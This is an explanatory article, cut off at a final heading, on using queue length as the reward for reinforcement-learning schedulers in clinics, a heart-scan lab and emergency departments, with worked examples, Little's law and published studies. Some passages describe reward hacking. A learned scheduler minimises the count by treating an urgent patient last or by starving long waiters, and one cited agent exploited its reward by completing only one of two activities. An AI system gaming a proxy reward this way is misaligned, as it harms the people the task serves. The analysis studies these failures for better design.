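# Queue length as a reward: how reinforcement-learning schedulers can miss urgency and individual waiting times

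## What a count of waiting patients measures

A scheduler is a person, rule or program that decides whom or what to serve next when more people, vehicles or jobs are waiting than the staff or machines can handle at once. Hospitals, road junctions and computer clusters all need schedulers. One way to build them is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its decisions by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many steps it learns to make the total reward as large as possible. The choice of reward therefore largely determines how the trained scheduler behaves.

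For a queue, a simple reward is minus the number of people waiting. The agent receives −3, a penalty, when three people are waiting and 0 when nobody is. The number is easy to record, and the choice is mathematically justified because the number waiting, added up over time, equals the total time people spend waiting. But this total doesn't depend on who waits, and the quickest way to reduce it is to serve the people who need the least time first. A scheduler that maximizes this reward can therefore leave an urgent patient who needs a long treatment until last.

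### The clinic as a learning problem

In queueing theory, the mathematical study of waiting lines, the only clinician at a walk-in clinic is the server, and the patients who have arrived but not yet begun treatment form the queue. Queue length is the number of patients in the queue at a given moment. Waiting time is how long a particular patient waits before treatment starts. Urgency is how much harm each further minute of waiting does to that patient, and is separate from how long the treatment will take.

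Wolff (2011), in *Little's Law and Related Results*, distinguishes the number of people in the queue from the number in the whole system, which includes anyone in treatment. Many scheduling papers minimise the second number. With a single clinician, the two differ by one person whenever the clinician is busy, so the choice between them matters little here.

Whenever the clinician becomes free, the agent observes the state, which is the information available to it at that moment. This might include how many patients are waiting, what each one needs and when each one arrived. The agent then takes an action by calling in a patient. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. Many training methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step later is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps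 later by γ², and so on. With γ = 1, every minute of the day has the same weight.

The agent can pick the patient who has waited longest only if the state includes arrival times, and even then it has no incentive to do so if the reward is still the count. Some designs handle part of this problem with a fixed rule. Dai and Gluzman (2020), in *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train policies whose state is only the number of jobs in each class. The learned policy chooses between classes, and a fixed rule serves jobs within each class in order of arrival, so any fairness within a class comes from that rule rather than from the reward.

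The true objective of the people running the clinic is to keep harm from delay low, but no sensor measures that harm. This situation is common. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that designers cannot access the true reward directly, so the agent learns from a proxy reward that they either infer from human feedback or write by hand. A reward equal to minus the queue length is a handwritten proxy.

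### Adding up the queue

Suppose a receptionist looks into the waiting room once a minute, writes down how many people are there, and adds up the entries when the last patient has gone in. A patient who waited 30 minutes appears in 30 of the entries and so contributes 30 to the total. The same goes for everyone else, each according to their own wait. So:

q(1) + q(2) + … + q(T) = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N

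Here q(t) is the queue length in minute t, T is the last minute of the day, wᵢ is the waiting time of patient i, and N is the number of patients. Both sides add up the same patient-minutes, the left by minute and the right by patient. Wolff draws each wait as a rectangle one unit high and as long as the wait. When the rectangles are stacked, their upper edge is the graph of the count over time, so the area under that graph is the sum of the waits.

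Little's law, the best-known theorem in queueing theory, is one division away. Divide both sides by T. The left side becomes the average queue length. The right side becomes N/T, the rate at which patients arrive, multiplied by the sum of the waits over N, which is the average wait:

average queue length = arrival rate × average waiting time

The usual shorthand is L = λW. John Little published a proof in 1961, and *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short version for a system that starts and ends the day empty. Little explains that the law holds because each customer in line adds one to the count while accumulating waiting time. The derivation doesn't assume a particular order of service or steady arrivals, and it is exact for one recorded day.

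An undiscounted penalty on queue length is therefore a penalty on the average wait, up to a constant. Authors in the field rely on this equivalence. In *RL-QN*, Liu, Xie and Modiano (2020) aim to minimise the average delay of jobs and treat the average backlog as an equivalent target. Dai and Gluzman use the long-run average number of jobs as their objective.

The equivalence holds only if the scheduler cannot change the number of arrivals. Little remarks that when the arrival rate is fixed in advance, the only way to lower the average number present is to lower the average wait. If an agent can turn patients away or delay their registration, the count can fall without anyone getting treatment sooner. The day must also end with an empty waiting room. Wolff shows that otherwise the sum of the waits exceeds the area under the graph by exactly the waiting time that falls after the cut-off. If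 a training run stops at six o'clock with five people still waiting, the reward leaves out the time they wait after six.

Little's law also holds for each class of patient, as Little points out. A clinic that counts urgent and routine patients separately can therefore work out the average wait for each group. A combined count gives only the overall average, which weights each group's average wait by its share of arrivals. Suppose one patient in twenty is urgent and the average urgent wait rises by an hour. The overall average rises by three minutes, and saving each routine patient a little over three minutes cancels out that increase.

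### Three patients at time zero

An example with three patients shows what a queue count leaves out. Patients A, B and C are in the waiting room when the clinic opens. A is urgent and needs 60 minutes of treatment. B and C are routine and need 10 and 20 minutes. If the clinician treats B, then C, then A, two people wait during B's 10 minutes and one waits during C's 20, so the queue length summed over each minute is (2 × 10) + (1 × 20) = 40. The individual waits are 0 minutes for B, 10 for C and 30 for A, which also add up to 40. If the clinician treats A first, then B, then C, B waits 60 minutes and C waits 70, for a total of 130.

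The table lists all six possible orders. The last column is based on the assumption that a minute of waiting harms A ten times as much as it harms B or C.

| Order of treatment | A waits | B waits | C waits | Sum of waits | Sum with A's minutes counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 70 | 130 | 130 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 80 | 60 | 140 | 140 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 0 | 70 | 80 | 170 |
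| C, A, B | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 | 280 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 310 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 320 |

The order B, C, A is the best of the six by the plain count but the second worst when A's minutes carry their extra weight, with a weighted total of 310, compared with 130 for treating A first. An agent that learns well from the plain count will therefore treat A, the urgent patient, last.

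The weight of ten is an assumption, and deciding where such weights should come from is hard. If A's minutes count less than three times as much as the others', B, C, A is still the best order on the weighted total. Between three and six, the best order is B, A, C. A should go first only if the weight is above six. That seems right, because treating a ten-minute patient first delays A by only ten minutes, while treating A first delays the other patient by an hour. Serving short tasks early is often sensible, but the count would rank the orders the same way no matter how urgent A's case was.

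Reward hacking occurs when an agent does well on a proxy but badly on the true objective. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with a precise version, in which a proxy is hackable if it ranks one policy strictly above another that is strictly better by the true reward. The three patients supply such a pair. "B, C, A" beats "A, B, C" by 90 patient-minutes on the count but loses by 180 on the weighted total. An agent can arrive at the worse order just by minimizing the count, without any intent to cheat. This is a small instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target.

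*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* defines the problem differently, as a state and action for which the proxy reward is far above the true one. In the clinic, while B is in treatment and A and C wait, the count gives −2 a minute and the weighted measure gives −11. This gap is a useful warning sign, but comparing policies is more decisive, because subtracting 9 from the proxy reward in every minute of the day would close the gap at this moment without changing the ranking of the policies.

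### Equal treatments, unequal waits

If all three treatments take 20 minutes, the first patient waits 0 minutes, the second 20 and the third 40, for a total of 60 in any order. Each of A's minutes still counts ten times, so the harm is 60 if A goes first, 240 if A goes second and 420 if A goes last. The count is the same for every order, so it gives the agent no basis for choosing among them. A's place in the order then depends on accidents, such as how the program breaks ties or what behavior the agent happened to learn early in training.

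This indifference isn't hackability in the strict sense, because the worse order never scores better on the count, but it can still do a lot of harm over a longer day. In a longer version of the example, treatments still take 20 minutes and three patients are there at opening time, but one more arrives every 20 minutes from minute 20 until minute 460, just as the clinician finishes with somebody, for a total of 26. Seeing patients in order of arrival keeps every wait to 40 minutes or less. If the clinician always takes the newest arrival instead, 24 patients are seen immediately, but two of those who were there at opening time wait 480 and 500 minutes.

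Under both rules, the waits add up to 980 minutes and two people are in the queue at every moment from opening until minute 480, so an agent receives the same reward, minute by minute, under either rule. Queueing researchers would call the treatment of the two forgotten patients starvation, the indefinite or extreme postponement of some items while others keep getting served. Each of the two patients adds one to the penalty in every minute they wait, but the five-hundredth minute of one person's wait adds no more than the first minute of somebody else's.

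Wolff illustrates the point with American banks and post offices, most of which replaced separate lines at each teller with a single line that feeds all tellers. If service times are random and unrelated to the order of service, and customers in separate lines move over when another teller falls idle, the switch does not change the distribution of the number of people in the building. By Little's law, the average wait also stays the same. But waits vary less, which customers have reason to care about. A graph of the number present would not reveal this change because, in Wolff's words, it shows "only how many customers are in the system, not which customers are there."

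### Why short tasks go first

When treatments differ in length, total waiting time is lowest if the shortest go first. The lecture notes *Reductions among Scheduling Problems; Single Machine Environments* (2009) give the classical argument. If a longer treatment comes immediately before a shorter one, swapping the two leaves every other patient's wait unchanged. The patient with the short treatment starts earlier by the length of the long one, and the patient with the long treatment starts later by the length of the short one, so the total falls by the difference. Starting from A, B, C, with a total of 130 minutes, swapping A with B saves 60 − 10 = 50 and gives 80. Swapping A with C saves a further 60 − 20 = 40 and gives 40. The order now runs from shortest to longest, so no such swap remains.

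That proof covers a group of patients who are all present at the start. A stronger result, which Gromoll and Keutel (2010) attribute to Schrage in *Invariance of fluid limits for the Shortest Remaining Processing Time*, applies when others keep arriving. If the server can interrupt a job and resume it later, always working on the job with the least work remaining gives the smallest possible number of jobs present at every moment, among all rules that never leave the server idle while work is waiting. Smith (1978), in *A New Proof of the Optimality of the Shortest Remaining Processing Time*, reached the same conclusion by comparing the remaining service times of jobs in two systems.

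The intuition behind these proofs is that shortest-first keeps the count low by leaving the unfinished work with as few people as possible, the ones who need the longest treatment. If the server has been busy throughout, the minutes of work left at any moment are the same under every order. Thirty minutes into the three-patient day, 60 minutes of work remain whichever order the clinician follows. Under A, B, C, that hour consists of half of A's treatment and all of B's and C's, so three patients remain. Under B, C, A, it is all A's treatment, so only one patient remains.

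A steady stream of short tasks can turn this into starvation. Suppose that C is absent and that, after opening, a routine patient who needs ten minutes arrives every ten minutes. If the clinician sees B and then each new patient on arrival, A waits until the arrivals stop, and the queue length stays at 1. If the clinician treats A first, routine patients accumulate during that hour, and six people are then waiting at any time until the arrivals stop. The penalty is one a minute while A is ignored, but six a minute after A has been treated first. Starving A therefore reduces the penalty, whereas starvation made no difference to it in the clinic with equal treatments.

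Treatments can seldom be interrupted, so the version of the rule without interruption, which picks the shortest job, finishes it and then picks again, matters more in practice. Gromoll and Keutel prove that on a very large scale, where any single job is tiny compared with the whole flow, this simpler rule produces the same queue lengths as the interrupting one and the same response times for the jobs that wait longest. Those are the jobs above the frontier, which is the size of the largest job the server has begun since it was last idle. They take orders of magnitude longer than jobs below the frontier, which get through almost at once on this scale. Gromoll and Keutel list long response times for large jobs and the need for accurate information about job sizes among the practical drawbacks of the interrupting rule.

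An agent can learn to favour short treatments only if something in the state predicts their length, such as a diagnosis or a booking category. Given that information, it may well find the rule by itself. Wherever Dai and Gluzman could compute the lowest achievable average count for a network they studied, their agents came close to it. One of their networks also shows that where a job goes next matters as well as how long it takes. One server there handles two classes of job. Jobs of one class leave the system when that server finishes with them, which lowers the count at once, while jobs of the other class move on to a second server and remain in the count. In a hospital, rewarding a low count over the whole building similarly favours a patient who will go home after the consultation over one who will go on to a scan, at least while the scanner has enough work to keep it busy.

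Making waits even is a different goal from keeping their total low or treating urgent patients promptly. *Minimising Waiting Time Variance in the Single Machine Problem* proves that the order with the least variance in waiting times is V-shaped: treatments get shorter up to the shortest one and longer after it. If a fourth patient, who needs 30 minutes, joins A, B and C, shortest-first gives waits of 0, 10, 30 and 60 minutes, with a total of 100 and a variance of 525. Treating the 20-minute patient before the 10-minute one gives waits of 0, 20, 30 and 60, which raises the total to 110 but lowers the variance to about 469, the lowest possible. Both orders treat A last, after a 60-minute wait.

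### What discounting changes

Everything so far took γ = 1. With a smaller discount factor the agent minimises

q(0) + γ·q(1) + γ²·q(2) + …

and a minute of waiting no longer costs the same at ten o'clock as at four. With one step per minute and γ = 0.99, which looks close to 1, a minute of waiting an hour from now counts for 0.55 and a minute eight hours from now for less than 0.01. The sum still adds up patient-minutes, but at prices that fall as the clock runs, so it no longer equals the total waiting time.

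Discounting limits the total penalty for a long wait. A patient who starts waiting now and waits w minutes adds a penalty of (1 − γʷ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a ten-minute wait adds 9.6, close to the undiscounted 10. A wait that never ends adds 100, the same as an undiscounted wait of an hour and forty minutes.

Discounting can change which plan ranks higher. Suppose a clinic can either spend 30 minutes preparing a room and then see three patients at once, or see two of them immediately and the third after 100 minutes. The waits total 90 minutes under the first plan and 100 under the second, so the first ranks higher without discounting. At γ = 0.99, the penalties are 78 and 63, so the second ranks higher despite the 100-minute wait.

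With a single server, shortest-remaining-first keeps the count at its minimum at every moment, so it also minimises the discounted sum for any γ. The choice of γ matters when a decision makes the queue longer now but shorter later, as with the room. Discounting also leaves the reward insensitive to the order of service. The clinic that served the newest arrivals first had the same queue length in every minute as the clinic that served the earliest first, so their discounted sums are equal for any γ.

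Published papers vary in how carefully they handle the mismatch. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Zheng, Zang and colleagues, 2019) uses the identity to justify a queue-length reward for traffic lights. Its proof sets γ to 1, although its stated training objective is discounted. Dai and Gluzman keep the undiscounted long-run average as their objective and use discounting only to help with estimation. Discounting makes their estimates of how good each state is much less noisy, but it adds a bias that they judge tolerable.

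## A children's heart-scan laboratory: a reward built on the number waiting

Lucile Packard Children's Hospital, at Stanford University, has a laboratory for echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart. Some of its patients are pregnant women having the fetus scanned. In *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab*, Sun, Tierney and colleagues (2025) simulated the laboratory and trained an agent to decide which patients go in next. The agent's reward consists mainly of penalties for the number of patients waiting, which Sun and colleagues list among the study's weaknesses. In the first version of the paper, they argue that this limits the agent's ability to make "urgency-sensitive decisions"; in a revised version from October 2026, they change the phrase to "patient-level decisions". The revision also includes the full reward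 formula, so readers can work out how much of the problem comes from penalizing the number waiting.

### The laboratory and its simulator

For their simulator, Sun and colleagues used one week of records, covering 184 patients, to estimate how many patients miss their appointments (about one in ten), how early or late the others arrive, and how long a scan takes (52 minutes on average). A simulated day starts at 8 am and has 38 appointments, so about 34 patients come. The laboratory has seven rooms and six sonographers, the specialists who perform the scans. Only one room is equipped for fetal scans, and only four of the sonographers can do them. Each scan needs a free room and a free sonographer, together called a pair.

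Thirty-four scans of 52 minutes each take roughly five hours per sonographer in a nine-hour day, so the laboratory has spare capacity on average. Queues form when several patients arrive together, when sonographers are away, or when more than one patient needs the fetal room.

Before training an agent, Sun and colleagues compared a set of hand-written rules. Some reserve pairs for particular appointments, and the version that reserves every pair is closest to the hospital's current practice. Others give each free pair to a patient who has already arrived. Over 365 simulated days, the rules without reservations had clearly shorter average waits. Sun and colleagues chose one of these rules as the standard for the agent. It first serves patients who arrived on time (within ten minutes of the appointment), then those who came late, then those who came early. Within each group, it takes whoever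 has waited longest.

### What the agent sees and what it can do

Once a minute, the agent receives a state of 13 numbers. Six are counts of waiting patients, grouped by whether they arrived early, on time or late and whether they need a fetal or non-fetal scan. The others are the free rooms and sonographers of each type, the sonographers on leave, and the time. The state contains no individual waiting times. If one on-time patient is waiting for a non-fetal scan, the count is 1 whether that patient has been there for two minutes or ninety.

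The agent then chooses to send in 0, 1 or 2 patients from each of the six groups. This gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations, though a lack of patients or rooms makes many of them impossible at any given moment. Sun and colleagues set the limit at two because the hand-written rules seldom required starting more than two patients from the same group in the same minute.

An action therefore specifies groups and numbers but not individual patients, so other code has to pick them. Under the paper's hand-written rules, the patient who has waited longest goes first, but the paper gives no such rule for the trained agent. If the simulator uses the same order for both, no one can be overtaken within a group, whatever the reward. If it uses another order, training won't correct it, because every member of a group adds the same amount to the penalty. *Automated decision-making for dynamic task assignment at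 scale* (Lo Bianco, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design for office work such as loan applications, where the agent matches employees to types of task. It specifies that within a type, the case that entered the system first goes first.

The heart-scan agent also cannot learn to favour quick scans, the main danger in the three-patient clinic, because nothing in its state predicts how long a scan will take. In the hospital's records, fetal scans averaged 56 minutes and the others 48, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the simulator draws both durations from the same distribution. This leaves the agent with few decisions that matter. It can choose between on-time and late patients, assign the fetal room, and decide whether to start an early arrival's scan or keep a pair free.

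### The penalty, term by term

The reward is the negative of the following penalties, added up each minute.

| Situation | Penalty per patient per minute |
|---|---|
| Arrived on time and is waiting | 4 |
| Arrived late and is waiting | 2 |
| Arrived on time or late and is waiting while a suitable pair is free | a further 10 |
| Is still waiting after 5 pm, whatever the time of arrival | a further 10 |
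| Is waiting or in a scan after 7 pm | a further 50 |

Early arrivals add nothing until 5 pm.

Suppose one non-fetal pair is free while an on-time patient and a late patient are both waiting for a non-fetal scan. Leaving the pair idle incurs a penalty of 4 + 2 + 10 + 10 = 26 a minute, because the idle term applies once for each patient who could use the pair. Sending in the late patient reduces the penalty to 4, and sending in the on-time patient reduces it to 2. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to use the pair and a weaker incentive to choose the on-time patient.

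The weights of 4 and 2 reflect punctuality. Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid a policy that makes people who keep to the schedule wait behind people who don't. The simulated patients have no attribute for medical urgency, so a very sick child who arrives fifteen minutes late gets the lower weight. Fetal and non-fetal patients have equal weights. Sun and colleagues say they tuned the numbers informally, without a clinical model of the harm caused by delay, and did not test how sensitive the results are to them.

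They added the idle term because they saw the agent leave pairs unused early in training while suitable patients waited. In principle the count alone should discourage this, since starting an on-time patient one minute sooner reduces the penalty by 4. But an agent that learns by trial and error can easily miss that reduction, because the penalty varies much more with who happens to arrive next. With the idle term, a wasted minute adds at least 12 to the penalty. The term mostly makes an existing incentive easier to find, and a scheduler that fills rooms promptly will seldom incur it.

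The two closing-time terms are meant instead to get everyone's scan finished within the working day. The penalty after 7 pm applies even to patients who are already being scanned and so are no longer waiting.

### What the trained agent did

Sun and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each possible action, on 30,000 simulated days. They then compared it with the hand-written rules over 365 more days. Its average waiting times were similar to those of the best hand-written rule but no better, and on more than 80% of days it took the same actions. It also incurred a larger penalty after 5 pm.

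The policies had few decisions to make and plenty of spare capacity, so close agreement is roughly what one would expect. The days on which they differed are more informative. The first version of the paper describes ten moments when the hand-written rule and the agent acted differently in the same situation. In five of them, the rule started a patient who had arrived early and the agent did not. At 8 am on one day, for example, a fetal patient had arrived early and a suitable pair was free, but the agent left the patient waiting.

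In the other five, the agent passed over a late patient. At 2:17 pm on one day, two late patients were waiting and there was capacity for both, but the agent started only one. The revised formula gives a penalty of 12 for each minute a late patient waits while a pair is free, so an agent that had fully learned its reward would have sent both in. Sun and colleagues mention several possible causes of these training failures, including too little experience of rare situations and a search that settles on a mediocre policy.

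They also found a gap of several minutes between the average waits of fetal and non-fetal patients. The gap appeared under every policy, including hand-written rules that reserved a room and a sonographer for fetal scans, so the agent's reward cannot be the only cause. Limited capacity is a more likely cause. Fetal appointments are an hour apart and share a single room, and they estimate that 29% of scans last more than an hour. When both kinds of patient were waiting, the agent tended to put fetal patients first, even though its reward weights them equally. This may be because a non-fetal patient can take the next free room, while a fetal patient who misses the fetal room has to wait for it again.

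Sun and colleagues acknowledge weak points in the comparison. All the agent's results come from one training run, and a second run with different random numbers might produce a noticeably better or worse policy. They did not check the simulator's waiting times against the hospital's or test the differences between policies statistically. The simulation also leaves out inpatients and emergencies, who compete for the same rooms in practice. The published waiting times are daily averages, so an occasional very long wait would be hard to see. With 34 patients, one person waiting an extra hour raises the day's average by less than two minutes. The agent never scheduled a real patient, so the study is evidence of a design limitation but not of harm to anyone.

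### Does the count explain the mismatch?

Sun and colleagues judge each policy by weighted waiting time, in minutes, with the minutes of on-time patients counted twice. They describe this and the reward as "related but not equivalent objectives", because the reward is a count and contains no individual waiting times. For most patients, however, the two are much closer than this suggests. Queue length added up over time equals the sum of the waits, and this holds for each group separately. Adding up the first two terms of the penalty over a whole day therefore gives

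4 × (on-time patients' waits) + 2 × (late patients' waits) = 2 × (weighted waiting time)

If two on-time patients wait 10 and 20 minutes and a late patient waits 30, the penalty is 4 × 30 + 2 × 30 = 180, and the weighted waiting time is 2 × 30 + 30 = 90. The penalty is double the weighted waiting time, so the same policy minimises both. For on-time and late patients, an agent that minimised these two penalty terms without discounting would therefore minimise the measure that Sun and colleagues use to evaluate it.

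Weighted waiting time doesn't depend on how waits are spread within a group. One on-time patient who waits an hour adds as much to it as six who wait ten minutes each. Leaving individual waiting times out of the reward therefore can't explain a poor result on that measure, so the mismatch has to come from the other parts of the design. Individual waits would matter to a hospital that cared about its longest waits, but neither the reward nor the evaluation accounts for those.

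One of these is the treatment of early arrivals. Before 5 pm the agent incurs no penalty for leaving them in the waiting room, while starting one of their scans occupies a pair for most of an hour, during which a patient whose wait does carry a penalty may arrive. Starting promptly still makes sense because the scan has to happen at some point, and it disrupts other patients least when a room would otherwise stand empty. Sun and colleagues make this argument for the early morning, and suggest that the agent failed to learn this because of the penalty's design and too little training.

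The effect is probably modest. The study's fitted distribution of arrival times implies that about 6% of patients come more than ten minutes early, or two a day, so nine days in ten would include at least one. The hand-written rule starts early arrivals whenever a pair is left over. The agent matched that rule on over 80% of days, so it must usually have started them too. Either choice changes the penalty so little that the agent's choice on the remaining days may be close to arbitrary.

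How long an early arrival can wait without penalty depends on whether the simulator moves that patient into the on-time group at the appointment time. If it does, the penalty starts then, and the agent has only kept to the schedule by waiting. Otherwise, the patient can wait until 5 pm without penalty. The simulator seems more likely to move patients, because one of the hand-written rules never serves the early group, yet nearly everyone gets a scan by the end of the day.

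Discounting is the other likely source, and it fits the extra penalty after closing time. The discount factor is 0.99 per minute. The paper gives the agent's effective planning horizon as "several hundred minutes" in one place and well under two hours in another. The second figure is right because, as in the clinic, all future minutes together weigh only as much as 100 undiscounted ones. At 8 am, the per-minute penalty of 50 for a patient still there at 7 pm is discounted to 0.07, far less than the penalty of 2 for a late patient waiting now. Even at 3 pm, the penalty of 10 for a patient waiting at 5 pm is discounted to 3.

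Sun and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest intermediate penalties for a growing backlog, so that the agent is penalised earlier in the day for unfinished work. The hand-written rule gets through the work early without planning ahead, because it fills every pair it can as soon as a patient is there. An agent has to learn that an idle room at ten in the morning leads to overtime in the evening, but a discount factor of 0.99 gives that overtime almost no weight in the morning's decisions. Discounting also makes the problem of early arrivals worse, because the main benefit of starting them at once is the capacity it frees later.

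It does less harm over shorter periods. It reduces the penalty for a 20-minute wait by 9%, which is unlikely to change many decisions about whom to send in next.

The closing-time terms also make the reward differ from weighted waiting time, which does not include overtime. After 7 pm, each patient being scanned incurs a penalty of 50 a minute but adds nothing to anyone's wait. An agent could therefore reasonably accept somewhat longer waits to finish sooner. In this study, though, the agent incurred more penalty after 5 pm and achieved no shorter waits, so that trade cannot explain why it did not do better.

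Nobody has measured these effects separately. Doing so would take further training runs in the same simulator: one with a discount factor much closer to 1, one with a penalty for early arrivals, and several repeats of the original to see how much the results vary by chance. The five late patients the agent passed over suggest imperfect training would still account for part of the shortfall.

### Is a count easier to learn from?

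Sun and colleagues deliberately based the reward on the number of patients waiting. They explain that waiting times depend on arrivals, breaks and absences in ways that are hard to predict, and that a reward based directly on waiting time was much harder for the network to fit. They give no figures for this and publish no comparison between agents trained on the two rewards.

Their choice of state may be part of the explanation. Suppose the penalty for each waiting patient rose with the time already waited. In a given minute, the penalty for one waiting patient would then be 2 after a two-minute wait and 90 after a ninety-minute wait. The agent's state is the same in both cases, so the network would have to predict two very different penalties from identical inputs, and could at best predict an average. Adding waiting times to the reward but not to the state would therefore make the reward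 look like noise. Sun and colleagues propose changing both in future work, but warn that a larger state would make training slower and harder.

With a penalty that rises in this way, one 60-minute wait totals 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830, while two 30-minute waits total 930. The count gives 60 in both cases. The rising penalty would discourage long waits, but it would move the reward further from weighted waiting time, which Sun and colleagues use to compare their policies.

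A designer could instead penalise the agent for each patient's whole wait when that wait ends. If every patient is eventually seen and there is no discounting, the total penalty is the same as with the count, but the agent learns the effects of its decisions much later. Lo Bianco and colleagues tried a version of this in which the agent received minus a case's cycle time, the time from its arrival to its completion, whenever a case finished. It did not work in early experiments. They attribute this to most decisions bringing no reward and to the long delay before a decision's consequences became visible. They switched to minus the number of cases in the system, multiplied by the time between events, and proved that this sums to minus the total cycle time when the discount factor is 1. With that reward, their agent matched or beat the best simple rule in simulations of five processes, four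 of them based on records from real organisations.

The same reasoning appears in factory scheduling. In *Learning to schedule job-shop problems* (2021), the goal is to shorten the makespan, the time until the last job is finished. The makespan is known only at the end, so using it as the reward would give the agent one number for a long series of decisions. The paper instead sets the reward at each step to minus the number of waiting jobs. This count is a proxy for the makespan, justified by the observation that the two are strongly associated.

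Middelhuis, Bukhsh and colleagues (2025), in *A Rollout-Based Algorithm and Reward Function for Efficient Resource Allocation*, ran the comparison missing from the heart-scan study, but on six simulated business processes. Each had two activities and two workers, which made it small enough to compute the best possible policy. They trained agents on several rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method. Agents that received minus the cycle time as their reward at each completion did no better than random choice in any of the six processes.

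The count did better, coming within 4% of the lowest possible average cycle time in two processes, but it did worse than random choice in the other four. In one of those, the average cycle time was about 60 times the optimum. Middelhuis and colleagues suggest that an agent that receives only penalties has trouble telling good actions from bad ones. They add that PPO works with totals over an episode, here one simulated run of 2,500 cases, so the same action in the same situation receives a lower cumulative reward late in an episode than early in it.

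A third reward complicates the argument that frequent feedback is what matters. It gives 1/(1 + cycle time) when a case finishes, so it is as delayed as the cycle-time penalty, but PPO came within 15% of the optimum with it in five of the six processes. However, this reward can favor a longer average cycle time. Two cases that take 1 and 10 units of time yield more total reward than two that take 5 each. In the sixth process, the agent exploited the reward by completing only one of the two activities, and the average cycle time rose to more than 300 times the optimum.

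Middelhuis and colleagues then kept the count as the reward but changed the training method. For each action available in a situation, their method simulates 100 possible continuations, adds up the penalties in each, and trains a network to pick the action with the best average. The resulting policies were statistically indistinguishable from the optimum in all six processes. How easy a reward is to learn from evidently depends heavily on the algorithm. A difficulty that Sun and colleagues had with a deep Q-network might disappear with another method, at least in a problem small enough to simulate so many times.

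The PPO comparison has a flaw that also matters for the heart-scan laboratory. Middelhuis and colleagues used a discount factor of 1 for the count reward and 0.999 for the others, so the agents differed in more than their reward. Discounting is a serious matter when a penalty falls due at the end of a wait because, as Middelhuis and colleagues point out, an agent can avoid such a penalty by postponing completions. In the laboratory, if the penalty were w when a patient went in after waiting w minutes, one more minute of delay would change its discounted value from w to 0.99 × (w + 1). Once w is above 99, the second number is smaller, so each further minute of delay would reduce the discounted penalty.

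A penalty based on the number of patients waiting has no such turning point. Each waiting patient adds to it every minute, however long they have already waited, so the agent always gains by ending a wait. If Sun and colleagues had kept their discount factor but penalized each wait only when it ended, the reward would have included individual waiting times, but it would also have given the agent an incentive to abandon the patients who had waited longest.

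## Emergency departments and operating theatres: rewards that include urgency

The simulated patients in the heart-scan laboratory had no attribute for urgency. Emergency departments use triage to record how urgently each arriving patient needs care. Australia and Canada, for example, use five triage levels, with level 1 for people who need treatment immediately. A designer can multiply each patient's waiting time by a weight for their level, much as the clinic example counted each of patient A's minutes ten times.

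### Waiting time multiplied by acuity

Lee and Lee (2020), in *Improving Emergency Department Efficiency by Patient Scheduling Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a deep Q-network on a reward of this kind. They took the routes that patients follow through their simulated department from the records of 11,357 people at a hospital in Seoul. Whenever a doctor, nurse or technician is free, the agent chooses the next patient. For choosing patient i for step j of the visit, it receives

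reward = −cᵢ × (wᵢ,₁ + wᵢ,₂ + … + wᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)

Here wᵢ,₁ is the patient's wait for the first step, wᵢ,₂ the wait for the second, and so on. The weight cᵢ is 30 for level 1, 15 for level 2 and 1 for levels 3, 4 and 5. Ten minutes of waiting at level 1 therefore count as much as five hours at level 3. Levels 3 to 5 make up 60% of arrivals, and the formula gives them all the same weight. Taken literally, it also counts the wait for triage again at every later step and never counts the wait for the last step.

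Lee and Lee compared the agent with six fixed rules over 50 simulated two-week periods at each of four arrival rates. They measured average weighted waiting time and how many patients stayed more than 60 minutes (level 1) or 180 minutes (level 2) beyond their average treatment time. The reward does not include the second measure. The table gives the percentage of level 1 and level 2 patients who exceeded these limits.

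| Rule | 7 arrivals an hour | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 38.6 | 95.5 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Shortest remaining treatment first | 24.3 | 40.4 | 38.0 | 31.4 |
| Acuity combined with remaining treatment | 11.1 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 30.4 |
| Acuity combined with weighted wait | 1.0 | 4.0 | 32.5 | 61.8 |
| Highest acuity first, then earliest arrival | 7.2 | 19.9 | 21.1 | 13.9 |
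| Trained agent | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The sixth rule, which compares the time left for a treatment with the time it should take, gave the same figures as first come, first served.

The last two columns describe an overloaded department. Every patient needs a doctor for triage and evaluation, which together take 21 minutes on average, so the three doctors can see at most 8.6 patients an hour. Beyond that rate the backlog grows, and some patients must go without treatment whatever the rule. The rule that combines acuity with weighted wait works badly under this load because its formula lets a level 5 patient overtake a level 1 patient after waiting 78 times as long. This hardly matters while queues are short, but once low-acuity patients have waited for days, many of them move ahead of new urgent arrivals.

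The agent did less well on average weighted waiting time, the measure closest to its reward. At seven arrivals an hour, the rule combining acuity with weighted wait almost matched it. At nine and ten, treating the highest acuity first gave a lower average than the agent, even though level 1 and 2 patients waited about seven times as long under that rule. This is probably because the average excludes patients who never leave the department. The reward also omits patients the agent never chooses, because it incurs a penalty only when it chooses a patient.

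It is hard to see why level 1 and 2 patients should wait longer under a rule that puts them first at every step than under the agent. Even at ten arrivals an hour, these patients need less than half of the doctors' time. Lee and Lee offer no explanation, which makes the agent's large lead over this rule less convincing.

### Squaring the wait

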